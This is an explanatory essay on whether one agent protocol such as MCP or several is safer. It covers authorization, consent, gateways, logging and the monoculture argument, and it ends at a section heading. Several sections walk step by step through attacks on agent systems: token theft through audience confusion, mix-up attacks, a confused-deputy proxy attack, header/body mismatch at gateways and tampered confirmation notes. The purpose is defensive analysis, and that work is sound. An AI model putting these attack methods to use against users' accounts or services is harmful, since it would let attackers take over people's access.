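# One dominant agent protocol or several: the consequences for safety

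## Agent protocols and how far they have converged

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. It can look up a customer record, run a database query or send an email. An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules that agents use to call tools or exchange messages with other agents. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. By 2026 it had become the usual way to connect an agent to its tools.

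When most agents connect to outside systems in the same way, an improvement or a flaw in that method can affect all of them. The size of the effect depends on what the agents share, and "one protocol" can mean several different things.

### One tool call through MCP

Language models could call tools before MCP existed. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, in which a developer gives the model a list of functions and the model can answer with a structured request to run one of them. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that each software framework described tools in its own way, so a tool written for one framework needed an adapter to work in another.

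MCP replaces those private conventions with a common one and divides the work among three parts. In its architecture overview, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project defines the host as the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates a separate client within itself to maintain a connection to each server, and the server is the program that offers the tools. Servers that run on the user's machine typically serve a single client. Remote servers serve many clients, so a fault in one can affect many users without any of them installing anything.

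Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York, and the assistant has a connection to a weather server. The exchange runs as follows, with message names and example values from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that covers tool calls:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
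2. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue and gives it to the language model along with the user's question.
3. The model generates a call, consisting of the tool's name and the argument "New York". The host intercepts it. At this point a host can show the call to the user and ask for permission.
4. The host passes the call to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request. The request carries an identifying number, the version of the protocol and a list of the features the client supports. The server runs the function.
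5. The server returns a result under the same number: 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write an answer.

Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs more input can also return a request for it instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the project's release post for that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a manager at the database company Supabase gives the example of a query that would delete data, which the user could confirm before it runs.

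A server's author controls both a tool's description and its result, and the model reads both. The protocol transmits this text unchanged, even if it is misleading. As is usual in internet standards, the MCP specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may set aside for a good reason. A client MUST treat a server's labels for its own tools as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A human SHOULD be able to refuse a tool call, but each host designs its own user interface. A host can therefore claim to implement MCP whether it asks the user before every call or never asks.

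### The arithmetic of connectors

Without a common protocol, every pair of application and tool needs its own connector, so N applications and M tools need N × M connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of N + M. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of agent protocols, describes MCP's purpose in these terms. The newsletter aicentral, in *MCP*, gives the example of ten applications and a hundred tools. Connecting every application to every tool takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors without a common protocol and 10 + 100 = 110 adapters with one. Adding an eleventh application then takes one more adapter instead of a hundred more connectors.

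A shared protocol reduces the number of integrations only when there are many applications and many tools. A single application with 100 tools needs 100 connectors without a protocol and 101 adapters with one.

The same arithmetic is a much weaker argument for one protocol over two. If half of the hundred tools supported one protocol, half supported another, and all ten applications supported both, the total would be 100 + 20 = 120 adapters, ten more than under a single protocol. Even if every application and every tool had to support both, the total would be 220, still far below 1,000. These totals explain why developers gave up private connectors, but not whether keeping a second protocol for the sake of safety would take too much work. They also treat all adapters as equal work and omit the labour of testing and updating them, which a second protocol would increase.

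### Agent to tool, agent to agent

MCP connects an agent to its tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets separately run agents delegate tasks to one another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the division with a restaurant whose manager agent has to order an ingredient urgently. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory system through MCP, then contacts the suppliers' agents through A2A. Each supplier's agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. The order becomes a task with its own identifier. The task can run over several turns, pause for more information or come back with a proposed substitute.

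The two relationships call for different kinds of trust. Lotfi and colleagues describe an MCP server as a subordinate of the host, which controls the connection, and an A2A agent as an opaque peer. The restaurant's agent cannot see which tools the supplier's agent uses or what happens to the data it hands over. A company can therefore route all its tool use through MCP and still talk to outside agents through A2A, through a rival protocol, or not at all. Dominance at one layer does not imply dominance at the other, and security findings about one protocol do not automatically apply to the other.

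The line between the layers is not fixed, though. Jones and Blount note that an agent's simpler skills could appear to other agents as MCP tools. MCP is also expanding to handle longer jobs. In a September 2026 talk reported in ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra described an extension called Tasks that lets a host give work to an agent on the server side and collect the result when it is ready, in some cases months later. This is close to what A2A does. If developers adopt Tasks widely, MCP could come to carry much of the traffic between agents as well.

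### The state of convergence

At the tool layer, the most quoted evidence is downloads of the software development kits (SDKs) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the libraries with which most developers build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, puts these at over 400 million a month, a fourfold increase within the year. On the same day, the MCP project reported close to half a billion for its "Tier 1" SDKs alone, the official libraries with the highest support rating. The counts are rough, since the two announcements differ by as much as 100 million downloads a month. Downloads have clearly grown, however. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that Anthropic's figure had passed 700 million by November, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier.

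A download, however, is one fetch of a package from a software repository. Automated build systems often fetch packages again each time they test or deploy a program, so a small team can generate thousands of downloads, while a single download can end up in a product that serves millions of people. The totals do not separate clients from servers, products in use from abandoned experiments, or current versions from old ones with known flaws. They miss developers who wrote their own MCP code. They also do not show what share of agents' actions passes through MCP and what share through direct connections.

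Counts of tool calls come closer to measuring actual use. According to ITmedia, Claude was handling more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible connectors in the first quarter of 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January, but this ratio is hard to interpret without the January number. One of the few recorded shares of use covers a single service, Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. A director there wrote for the July release that agents now make nearly 20% of the service's monthly interactive queries. All of these figures come from organisations with a stake in MCP's success.

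Stronger evidence for MCP's dominance is that companies adopted it when they could have promoted something of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced support in March 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division followed, according to aicentral. MCP was the only one of the four protocols in Ehtesham and colleagues' survey meant for connecting agents to tools, while the other three connected agents to each other.

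Two of those three protocols soon merged. IBM Research launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, a month before Google launched A2A. At the end of August, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced that ACP would merge into A2A and that the ACP team would wind down active development. The third, the Agent Network Protocol, was not part of the merger. It relies on decentralised identities for agents that meet on the open internet.

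A2A's adoption is harder to judge than MCP's. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counts supporters and lists integration into the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but an organisation can be a supporter without running A2A in a live system. Some concrete deployments exist. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei made A2A the standard link between the assistant in its operating system and the agents inside apps. However, there is no figure for A2A messages to compare with the billion monthly tool calls. The companies that sponsor agent-to-agent standards have largely converged, but there is still much less evidence of use at that layer.

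One foundation now also hosts the leading protocols at both layers, although they remain separate. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new neutral home for agent software set up by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* names two other founding projects: goose, an agent program from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving agents instructions about a software project. A2A moved into the same foundation in August 2026. By then, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

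### Four things that agents can share

A "single protocol" may mean that agents share a specification, SDK code, a registry or a body that decides on changes. They can share any one of these without the others.

The **specification** is the written set of rules. The fifth release of MCP's specification, in July 2026, tightened the rules on authorization. Two developers who follow the same specification can write programs in different languages, without sharing any code, and the programs will still work together. The programs will also share any flaws in the specification's design. Lotfi and colleagues stress that tests of individual programs cannot uncover a gap in the specification, because a program with the gap is doing exactly what the rules allow. Programs that share a specification can still use different message formats. A2A, for example, defines its tasks and messages in the abstract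 and offers three ways to encode them.

Most developers use **SDK code** so that they do not have to implement the specification themselves. In July 2026, MCP had SDKs at Tier 1, its top rating, in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and a Ruby SDK has since reached that tier. Each SDK has its own code, so a programming error in the Python SDK need not occur in the Go one. Use is nonetheless concentrated in the TypeScript and Python SDKs. The project reported in July that each had passed a billion total downloads. Other companies also build frameworks on the official SDKs, such as Manufact's open-source mcp-use, and a developer who picks such a framework also depends on the SDK underneath it, perhaps without noticing.

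A **registry** is a catalogue where people or agents can find servers and install them. Anthropic's directory of connectors for Claude held over 950 MCP servers in July 2026. Faisal's figure for November is more than 10,000 connectors available for Claude, which may be a wider count. A registry's users all rely on its operator to make sure that a name leads to the right program, so a compromised registry is a distinct kind of danger. A protocol can work without a registry, since a user can give a host the address of a server directly. Jones and Blount explain that A2A standardises the Agent Card and where software looks for it, and lets each organisation choose a public catalogue, an internal one or none.

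The **deciding body** controls what the next version contains. In MCP's governance model (Model Context Protocol, 2025), anyone can propose a change, core maintainers guide the specification's evolution, and a very small group of lead maintainers makes the final decision. The maintainers are named individuals, and the project's governance page lists no seats reserved for companies. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 2,500 contributors since the launch. A2A, by contrast, has company representatives on its technical steering committee. When ACP merged into A2A, Blair joined the committee on behalf of IBM, alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and four other companies. Moving both projects into one foundation did not by itself merge these two groups.

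Faults and repairs travel differently through each of the four.

| What agents share | How far a fault reaches | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every program that follows the rules, in any language | Maintainers revise the text, and each developer adopts the new version |
| SDK code | Every program that contains the faulty version of that library | Maintainers publish a corrected library, and each developer updates |
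| Registry | Everyone who installs or updates through a bad entry | The operator removes the entry, and users deal with the copies they already have |
| Deciding body | Later versions of the specification and of the SDKs that follow it | The same people, or their successors, reverse the decision in a later version |

In every row except the last, the repair depends on people both inside and outside the project. Since July 2026, the maintainers have also guaranteed at least twelve months between marking a feature as obsolete and removing it. This gives developers time to adapt, but it also keeps the old feature in circulation for at least that long, even when it is being dropped for security reasons.

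There are three positions on how convergence affects safety, all based on these facts. Supporters of a single protocol say it makes agents safer because maintainers can improve authorization, consent and logging in one place for everyone. Critics apply the monoculture argument from computer security, that very similar systems are less safe because one flaw or one compromised registry can affect many of them at once. A third group wants several independent teams to implement one specification, so that agents can work together without all running the same code.

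## The case for one protocol: a single place for authorization, consent and logging

The first version of MCP, published in November 2024, had no rules on authorization in its core protocol. Each client and server could agree on their own scheme, and the specification included a promise to consider the matter later (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Every pair of developers therefore had to work out how a user grants access, what the grant covers, and whether a credential for one service also works at another. Teams that work on these questions separately can easily repeat each other's mistakes.

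Supporters of a single protocol want specialists to solve such a problem once. Other companies review the solution, SDK maintainers build it into their libraries, and a developer who has never heard of the attack gets the protection by updating a package. According to the Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 release post, developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, so a shared solution could save them a lot of work.

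MCP has some of the processes for revising and testing a shared standard that this argument depends on. den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec*, a blog post from spring 2025, called the first authorization rules a start that needed more work and asked for comments on a revision. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes the company's own contributions. For the July 2026 version, the maintainers published a release candidate ten weeks ahead so that others could try it on real workloads. They also adopted a rule that no change to the core standard becomes final until the project's shared test suite contains a matching test (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project uses the same suite to rate the official SDKs, and all four Tier 1 SDKs supported the new version on the day of its release.

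Suppose twelve teams each build a private connection, and each has a one-in-five chance of forgetting a certain check. On average, 2.4 of the twelve connections will lack the check. If all twelve teams instead use one shared design with the same chance of error, the average is still 2.4, because there is a one-in-five chance that all twelve connections lack it. Sharing a design helps only if joint review makes errors rarer, or if the maintainers can repair an error faster than twelve separate teams would find and repair theirs. MCP's authorization rules can be used to check whether either happens.

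### From a refused request to a token

MCP's rules build on OAuth, the web standard by which a user lets one program act on an account elsewhere without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents as proof of permission. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user asks it to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store. The file store is a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted before. A separate authorization server handles the login and issues tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the page of the specification that sets out the procedure, the exchange runs as follows:

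1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses it with the web's standard code 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. It can also state which permission the request needs, such as reading files.
2. The assistant fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the file store accepts. It chooses one, downloads that server's description of its addresses and features, and records the server's identifier, known as the issuer.
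3. The assistant identifies itself. In the method that MCP now recommends, its identifier is a web address, and the authorization server fetches a description of the assistant from there. If the two sides have an earlier arrangement, the assistant uses the identifier from that. An older method, dynamic client registration, has the authorization server create a new record for each unfamiliar client.
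4. The assistant generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. It then opens the user's browser at the authorization server, passing along the fingerprint, the permissions it wants and, in a field called `resource`, the address of the file store. The user logs in and approves.
5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code and, in a field called `iss`, its own identifier. The assistant compares this with the issuer it recorded in step 2 and stops if the two differ.
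6. The assistant sends the code to the authorization server together with the original secret. The authorization server issues a token only if the secret matches the fingerprint from step 4. This protection is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and it makes the code useless to anyone who intercepts it without the secret.
7. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached. The file store must check that the token is meant for this particular server before it returns the presentation.

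If the assistant later tries to delete a file with a token that only covers reading, the file store can return a 403 error that names the missing permission. The assistant then asks the authorization server again for a wider grant. An agent can thus start with few permissions and gain others as it needs them. Dissanayaka notes that each increase creates a separate event that can be audited.

### A malicious server that wants another service's token

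Suppose the user also connects the assistant to a recipe server run by an attacker. The recipe server and the file store list the same authorization server, an identity provider that many services use. The user logs in and approves access to recipes, and the assistant sends the resulting token to the recipe server. The attacker now has a genuine token from an issuer that the file store trusts, and presents it to the file store.

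A file store that checked only the issuer and the expiry date might accept a token issued for a recipe server. Dissanayaka calls this failure audience confusion and describes it as the most common exploit in live systems, but doesn't give a count. MCP prevents it with two rules. The client must put the address of the server it is about to use in the `resource` field, so the authorization server issues the token for the recipe server. The file store must then reject any token intended for another server.

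The defence also requires the authorization server to support this way of tying a token to its destination, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). If that server ignores the `resource` field, the file store may be unable to tell a token meant for itself from one meant for the recipe server. A file store that follows the rules must then refuse both, which locks out honest users and gives its operator a reason to relax the check.

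The attacker can also try to steal the temporary code. This time the recipe server lists an authorization server that the attacker controls. The assistant records the attacker's issuer and opens the browser there, but the attacker forwards the browser to the honest authorization server and puts the file store's address in the `resource` field. The user sees a genuine login page and approves. The honest server returns a code to the assistant, which would normally send it to the attacker's server. PKCE does not prevent this, because the assistant would send the secret along with the code.

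The issuer check stops this second attack, known as a mix-up attack. The honest server's identifier arrives with the code, in the `iss` field, and because it does not match the attacker's issuer, the assistant stops before sending anything. According to the release candidate's announcement, such attacks are more common in MCP's usual arrangement, where one client talks to many servers. Clients must compare the `iss` field when it is present, but the specification only recommends that authorization servers include it. If the honest server omits the field and the attacker's description does not indicate that one will be sent, the assistant still sends the code. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version.

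Neither rule limits what the recipe server can do with access the user actually granted it, and neither lets the assistant determine whether a request makes sense. As Dissanayaka puts it, OAuth can confirm that a grant is valid, but not that the agent should have wanted to use it.

### Five versions in twenty months

The maintainers arrived at these rules in stages. The table gives the changes that bear on authorization and consent.

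| Version | What it added | Hole it closed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tools and other basic features, with no authorization rules | None: each client and server could use a private scheme |
| March 2025 | Authorization based on OAuth 2.1, and labels for read-only and destructive tools | The lack of any common way to grant and limit access |
| June 2025 | A document in which each server names its authorization server, the compulsory `resource` field, and requests for user input | Malicious servers obtaining tokens that work elsewhere |
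| November 2025 | Client identification by web address, and permissions that an agent can request as it goes | Reliance on separate registration with each service, and broad permissions at the outset |
| July 2026 | The issuer check, client credentials tied to one authorization server, and limits on when a server may prompt the user | Mix-up attacks, reuse of credentials at the wrong server, and prompts unconnected to any request |

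In the March 2025 design, the client used the MCP server's own address to work out where to request authorization, and fell back on default addresses if it found no description there (Model Context Protocol (2025)). The June version, released twelve weeks later, let each server point to a separate authorization server instead and made the `resource` field compulsory. Twelve weeks is quick for a standard with many companies behind it, and a single revision fixed the shared specification. Until then, however, a developer could follow the official rules and still build a client that left its tokens open to reuse.

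The issuer check took longer to become mandatory. Dissanayaka notes that the November 2025 version encouraged it and the July 2026 version required it of clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it alongside a rule that a client must store its credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and must never present them to another server. The same release deprecates dynamic client registration but keeps it available for authorization servers that do not support the newer method.

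These improvements support shared security rules more clearly than they support a single agent protocol. Both the `resource` field and the issuer check come from general OAuth standards that predate MCP. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) accordingly presents the July changes as a clarification of which parties trust each other. A second agent protocol could adopt the same standards, and its maintainers would not have to rediscover the attacks. They would still have to choose among OAuth's many options, build those choices into their own SDKs and test them, which is the work a single protocol saves.

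### Asking the user in the middle of a call

Under OAuth, the user consents at login, and again only if the agent needs a wider permission. Dissanayaka points out that the agent may still be acting on that approval hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. Permission to change files, for example, covers both correcting a typo and emptying a folder.

MCP has a separate mechanism for individual actions, called elicitation, which was introduced in the June 2025 version and rebuilt in the July 2026 version. Suppose an agent calls a tool that deletes files. Before deleting anything, the server returns a result marked `input_required`, which contains a question ("Delete 3 files?") and the form of answer it expects, here yes or no. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer, and the server either deletes the files or cancels the deletion. The server does not have to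 hold a connection open while the user decides, and because the second request contains everything needed, a different copy of the server can finish the job.

The July version also turned an earlier recommendation into a requirement that a server ask for input only while it is processing a request from the client. Every question therefore traces back to something the user or the agent started, so a server cannot ask for a password unprompted while the user is busy with other work.

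A server's author can write such a confirmation once, and it works in every host that supports the feature. With private integrations, the author would have to write it again for each host. Newer features can also use the same consent and audit path as ordinary tool calls. For example, MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display interactive pages inside the host, sends the user's actions on those pages through that path.

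However, the retry gives a hostile client a chance to tamper with the server's record of its progress. The server can return this record as a note with its question, and the client sends it back with the answer. In the project's own example, the note is a string that anyone can decode into a list of three files to delete. After the user agrees to delete those three, the client could add others to the list. A developer whose server relies on the note therefore has to protect it, for example with a cryptographic signature.

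Elicitation can catch an agent's mistake before an honest server acts on it, but it offers little protection against a malicious server or a careless host. The server controls when to request the user's input, and a malicious server has no reason to send a request. The reply contains no proof that a person gave it, so a host could accept every request automatically and its messages would look the same as if the user had answered.

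### Gateways and the July 2026 headers

A company with hundreds of MCP servers may not want to depend on each one to apply the company's policies. It can instead send calls through a gateway, a program that checks, routes and records them. Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, offers a single MCP address for many tools and manages identity and monitoring centrally, according to a Microsoft vice-president's comment in the July release post.

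Until then, a gateway had to look inside the message to find out which tool a call was for. This meant decrypting the connection and parsing the entire body, according to Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal behind the change. The July version copies the key facts into headers, the short labelled lines that precede the body of a web request. `Mcp-Method` gives the operation, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that every request also carries the caller's token in a header.

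A gateway can use these three headers to let the marketing team's assistant call `search` but not `delete_file`. It can also record the time, the tool and the token's holder for each call. It still has to decrypt the connection, since web encryption covers the headers too, but it no longer has to interpret the body.

If a gateway checks only a request's header but the server acts on the body, an attacker could write `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. The gateway would approve the search, and the server would delete the file. TrueFoundry's *MCP Streamable HTTP Wire Protocol*, an explanation from a company that sells gateways, gives this danger as the reason for a rule that servers must reject a request whose headers and body disagree. The gateway's decision is therefore reliable only if the servers behind it enforce that rule. An operator who doubts that they do can have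 the gateway compare the header and body itself, but then the gateway must read the body too.

The headers also leave out most of what a call will do. A gateway reading only the headers of a call to a database tool named `query` cannot distinguish a query that reads a table from one that erases it. The July version lets a tool's author choose inputs to be copied into extra headers, which helps if the author chooses the inputs that matter.

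Authorization can also be centralized. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization that lets a company's administrators grant access to MCP servers through its identity provider. Employees then connect to the approved servers when they log in, without a separate OAuth prompt for each one. This is the single place for authorization that supporters of one protocol have in mind, and it replaces each employee's consent with an administrator's decision.

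A gateway is itself a component that many agents share, and sharing can create a hole that a direct connection would not have. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives an example in which a proxy, a server that passes requests on to an outside service, connects many clients to that service under one fixed identifier. The attack takes four steps:

1. A user approves access through the proxy. The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that this user has approved the proxy's identifier.
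2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address of their own as the place to send the code, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks on the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the proxy sends its authorization code to the attacker.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the outside service as that user.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party. The outside service cannot tell the proxy's clients apart, so the proxy must do so. MCP's guidance requires the proxy to keep a record of the clients each user has approved. Before it sends a user to the outside service, it must also show its own consent page with the client's name and the address that will receive the token.

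A gateway may also hold credentials for every service behind it, in which case an attacker who takes it over gains far more than one who takes over a single server. The gateway's records can be incomplete too, because a local server typically exchanges messages directly with a host on the same machine, and its calls can bypass the company's gateway.

### The Logging feature and the missing audit trail

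Logging is the weakest part of the case for a single protocol. MCP has had a feature called Logging since its first version, but it carried diagnostic messages from the server to the client, such as a warning that a database was responding slowly. The client could choose how much detail to receive, and the server's author decided what to report. The feature did not provide an audit trail, because it did not require anyone to record who had called which tool, with what inputs and with whose approval, or to protect such a record from alteration.

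In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated Logging, with the usual notice of at least twelve months. Jaiswal says they did so because it duplicated more capable existing tools. The maintainers recommended that local servers write to stderr, the standard text output that programs use for errors and diagnostics. For structured monitoring, they recommended OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from many kinds of software.

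The feature never provided an audit trail, so investigators don't lose one through this change. But the shared standard for logging is now outside MCP, and a rival agent protocol could use it just as easily.

MCP still provides a way to connect records from different programs. The July version documents fixed names for the identifiers that link one step of a job to the next. Several SDKs and tools already passed such identifiers along. With common names, monitoring software can follow a call from the host through the client and the server to whatever the server contacts next, and show every step in one history. A program that ignores the convention leaves a gap in that history, and each program's developer still decides what else to record.

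One of MCP's authorization rules may do more for accountability than the Logging feature did. The rule forbids a server to pass the client's token on to another service. If the file store used the assistant's token to reach a storage service, the storage service's log might attribute the request to the assistant, and investigators would have trouble tracing it to the file store. Because the file store must instead obtain its own token, the storage service can identify the program that called it.

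### What a protocol can enforce

The main objection to this case is that a single protocol gives everyone little more than the same good advice. The first principle in the MCP specification's section on trust and safety is that users must explicitly consent to and understand all access to their data and all operations (Model Context Protocol). But the same section states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and that developers should build consent and access controls into their own applications.

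The reply is too strong for rules that govern the messages themselves, because the program at the other end can detect a breach and refuse to continue. A server that requires authorization rejects a client without a token. A client must abandon a login if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE, or if it advertises that it sends an `iss` field but omits it. When SDK maintainers build these checks into a library, programs that use it refuse to continue if a careless developer on the other side has broken the rules. The specification also requires clients and servers to store tokens securely, but neither can check whether the other does.

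MCP makes authorization optional, so even the strictest of these rules applies only to those who choose to use it. Remote servers that support authorization SHOULD follow the official procedure. Local servers that exchange messages directly with the host SHOULD NOT follow it, and instead take their credentials from settings on the user's machine. A developer can therefore publish a remote server that anyone may use without logging in and still conform to MCP. Finding out how many developers do this would require examining the servers in use, not just the standard.

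Other safeguards are optional for developers. The protocol lets a server ask before it deletes files, a gateway see which tool a call is for, and an agent request only the permissions it needs. Sharing these features is useful because they work even between programs that were developed independently. But the protocol doesn't ensure that the server asks, that the operator writes a sensible policy, or that the agent starts with narrow permissions.

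The host is responsible for the rest, including whether the user sees a tool call before it runs. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project, which can give feedback on proposals but not accept them, calls how a host checks its own users' identity "a host concern, not a protocol concern", and leaves the origin of servers to the project's registry efforts. For local servers, the official guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the full command and wait for the user's approval, which helps only if the user recognises a dangerous command. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment that would limit the damage from a hostile program even if the user missed the danger.

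A new version of a protocol can also change which tasks it handles and which it leaves to developers. Until July 2026, a remote server could use MCP's sessions to track a series of calls from the same client. The new version removed sessions to make servers easier to run at scale. A shop's server, for example, now creates an identifier for each shopping basket, and the agent sends it back with every call. If the server accepts the identifier without checking whose basket it is, anyone who guesses or steals it can change another customer's order. Under MCP's guidance, developers should tie each identifier to a user whose token they have verified. Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that teams that relied on sessions for such context can no longer do so.

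Akamai (2026), which sells network security, concluded that the new version of the protocol removes or reduces some long-standing risks and shifts others elsewhere. Its senior director of threat research, Maxim Zavodchik, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are now "entirely dependent on how developers implement them". That is a fair description of the shopping basket, because an SDK can generate identifiers that are hard to guess, but only the shop's developer can make the server check which customer owns which basket. It goes too far for the issuer check and the rules on tokens, which became stricter in the same release.

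## The case against one protocol: the software monoculture argument

The opposing case, the monoculture argument, is two decades older than MCP. Security specialists made it mostly about Microsoft Windows and borrowed the word from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) quotes a 2002 letter in which two biologists observed that one operating system's dominance had made it easier for people to share data and for viruses to multiply.

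### The 2003 report on Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) gave the monoculture argument its best-known form. By one market researcher's count, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the report, and RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) described the association as a trade group close to most of Microsoft's major competitors. That is a reason to be cautious about the passages on Microsoft's conduct, but the reasoning about identical systems does not depend on them.

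According to Geer and colleagues, an attack on computers can threaten a whole society in two ways. The attacker can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as an air traffic control system, or start a cascade in which each infected computer infects others. A country can assign its best people to protect a few unique targets. Cascades happen among millions of ordinary computers whose owners know little about security, and a country cannot protect all of those the same way. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copied themselves from machine to machine, spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

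Spare computers with the same flaw do not stop a cascade, because the same attack works on all of them. A spare generator does protect a hospital from a random breakdown, because both generators are unlikely to fail on the same night. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguish redundancy (having more of the same thing) from diversification (having different things).

The distinction also applies to agents that check each other's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one language model can all fail on the same input, and that people may then mistake their agreement for confirmation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that as a fleet of agents on one model grows, the risks specific to each agent average out, but the risk from a bad model update that affects all of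 them does not shrink. Both papers concern a shared model, which the agents would still have in common if they switched to different protocols.

Slow patching made the Windows problem worse. Microsoft had issued 39 patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in government or in any critical industry. They also called for published interfaces and common standards, so that different systems could work together. They were thus arguing against one dominant product and for shared protocols, which makes their report harder to use against MCP.

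The paper also contains complaints about Microsoft that have little bearing on MCP, such as secret interfaces that locked customers in. MCP's specification and official SDKs are public. But the monoculture argument applies even when the supplier behaves well. According to RCPmag's *Report: Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk* (2003), co-author Perry Metzger said the problem would be the same if every machine ran Mac OS X.

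### Attraction, speed and simultaneous failure

In *Monoculture* (Freedom to Tinker, 2004), the computer scientist Ed Felten called the extra security risk of a popular product its "monoculture penalty". The penalty arises because attackers prefer to target popular products, and because an attack on one spreads quickly when most of the machines it reaches run that product. Geer and colleagues were also concerned that the victims would fail together, leaving too few working systems to take over their work.

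A single protocol can be a more attractive target than several, as some invented figures show. Suppose it costs $1 million to find and exploit a flaw in any one protocol, and access to all the world's agents is worth $3 million. If all the agents use one protocol, the attack is profitable. If they are split equally among five, access to the agents on each is worth only $600,000, and no attack is profitable. Many criminals would reason this way, but a government that wants access to one particular ministry would not.

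In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, his side of a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney, Geer (2004) added that attackers in a monoculture need less skill because they have to know only one target well. Professional attackers can then hide among the resulting crowd of amateurs. He worried more about undisclosed flaws, which nobody can patch and which attackers can exploit almost everywhere in a monoculture.

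This part of the argument applies well to agents. A flaw in the most popular MCP SDK is worth more to an attacker than the same flaw in an obscure library. But popularity also attracts researchers who report flaws, so we cannot tell from popularity alone whether a popular protocol has more undiscovered flaws than a rare one.

How fast an attack spreads depends on the share of machines it can infect. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect three others at random before someone cleans it. If all computers have the flaw, one infection leads to three, then nine, then 27. If only one in five has it, each infection leads to an average of 0.6 more, and the outbreak dies out. In this example, an outbreak tends to grow only if more than one in three computers has the flaw.

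Geer defined a monoculture by such a threshold. The systems need not be identical, but enough of them must share a vulnerability, and people may discover the threshold only after crossing it. In a later ACM Queue essay, *The Evolution of Security*, he cited a George Mason University simulation in which the risk of general collapse jumped when about 40% of computers were alike. That figure applies to the simulated network, and there is no particular reason to expect the same one for agents.

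The comparison with worms is weaker for agents that use tools. A worm on a Windows computer could contact other computers directly, whereas MCP servers mostly answer requests, and hosts don't ordinarily call each other. Even if a malicious remote server harmed all its users, the harm could spread from one agent to another only through a separate channel, such as A2A messages or documents that several agents read and edit.

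### Geer's exemption for protocols

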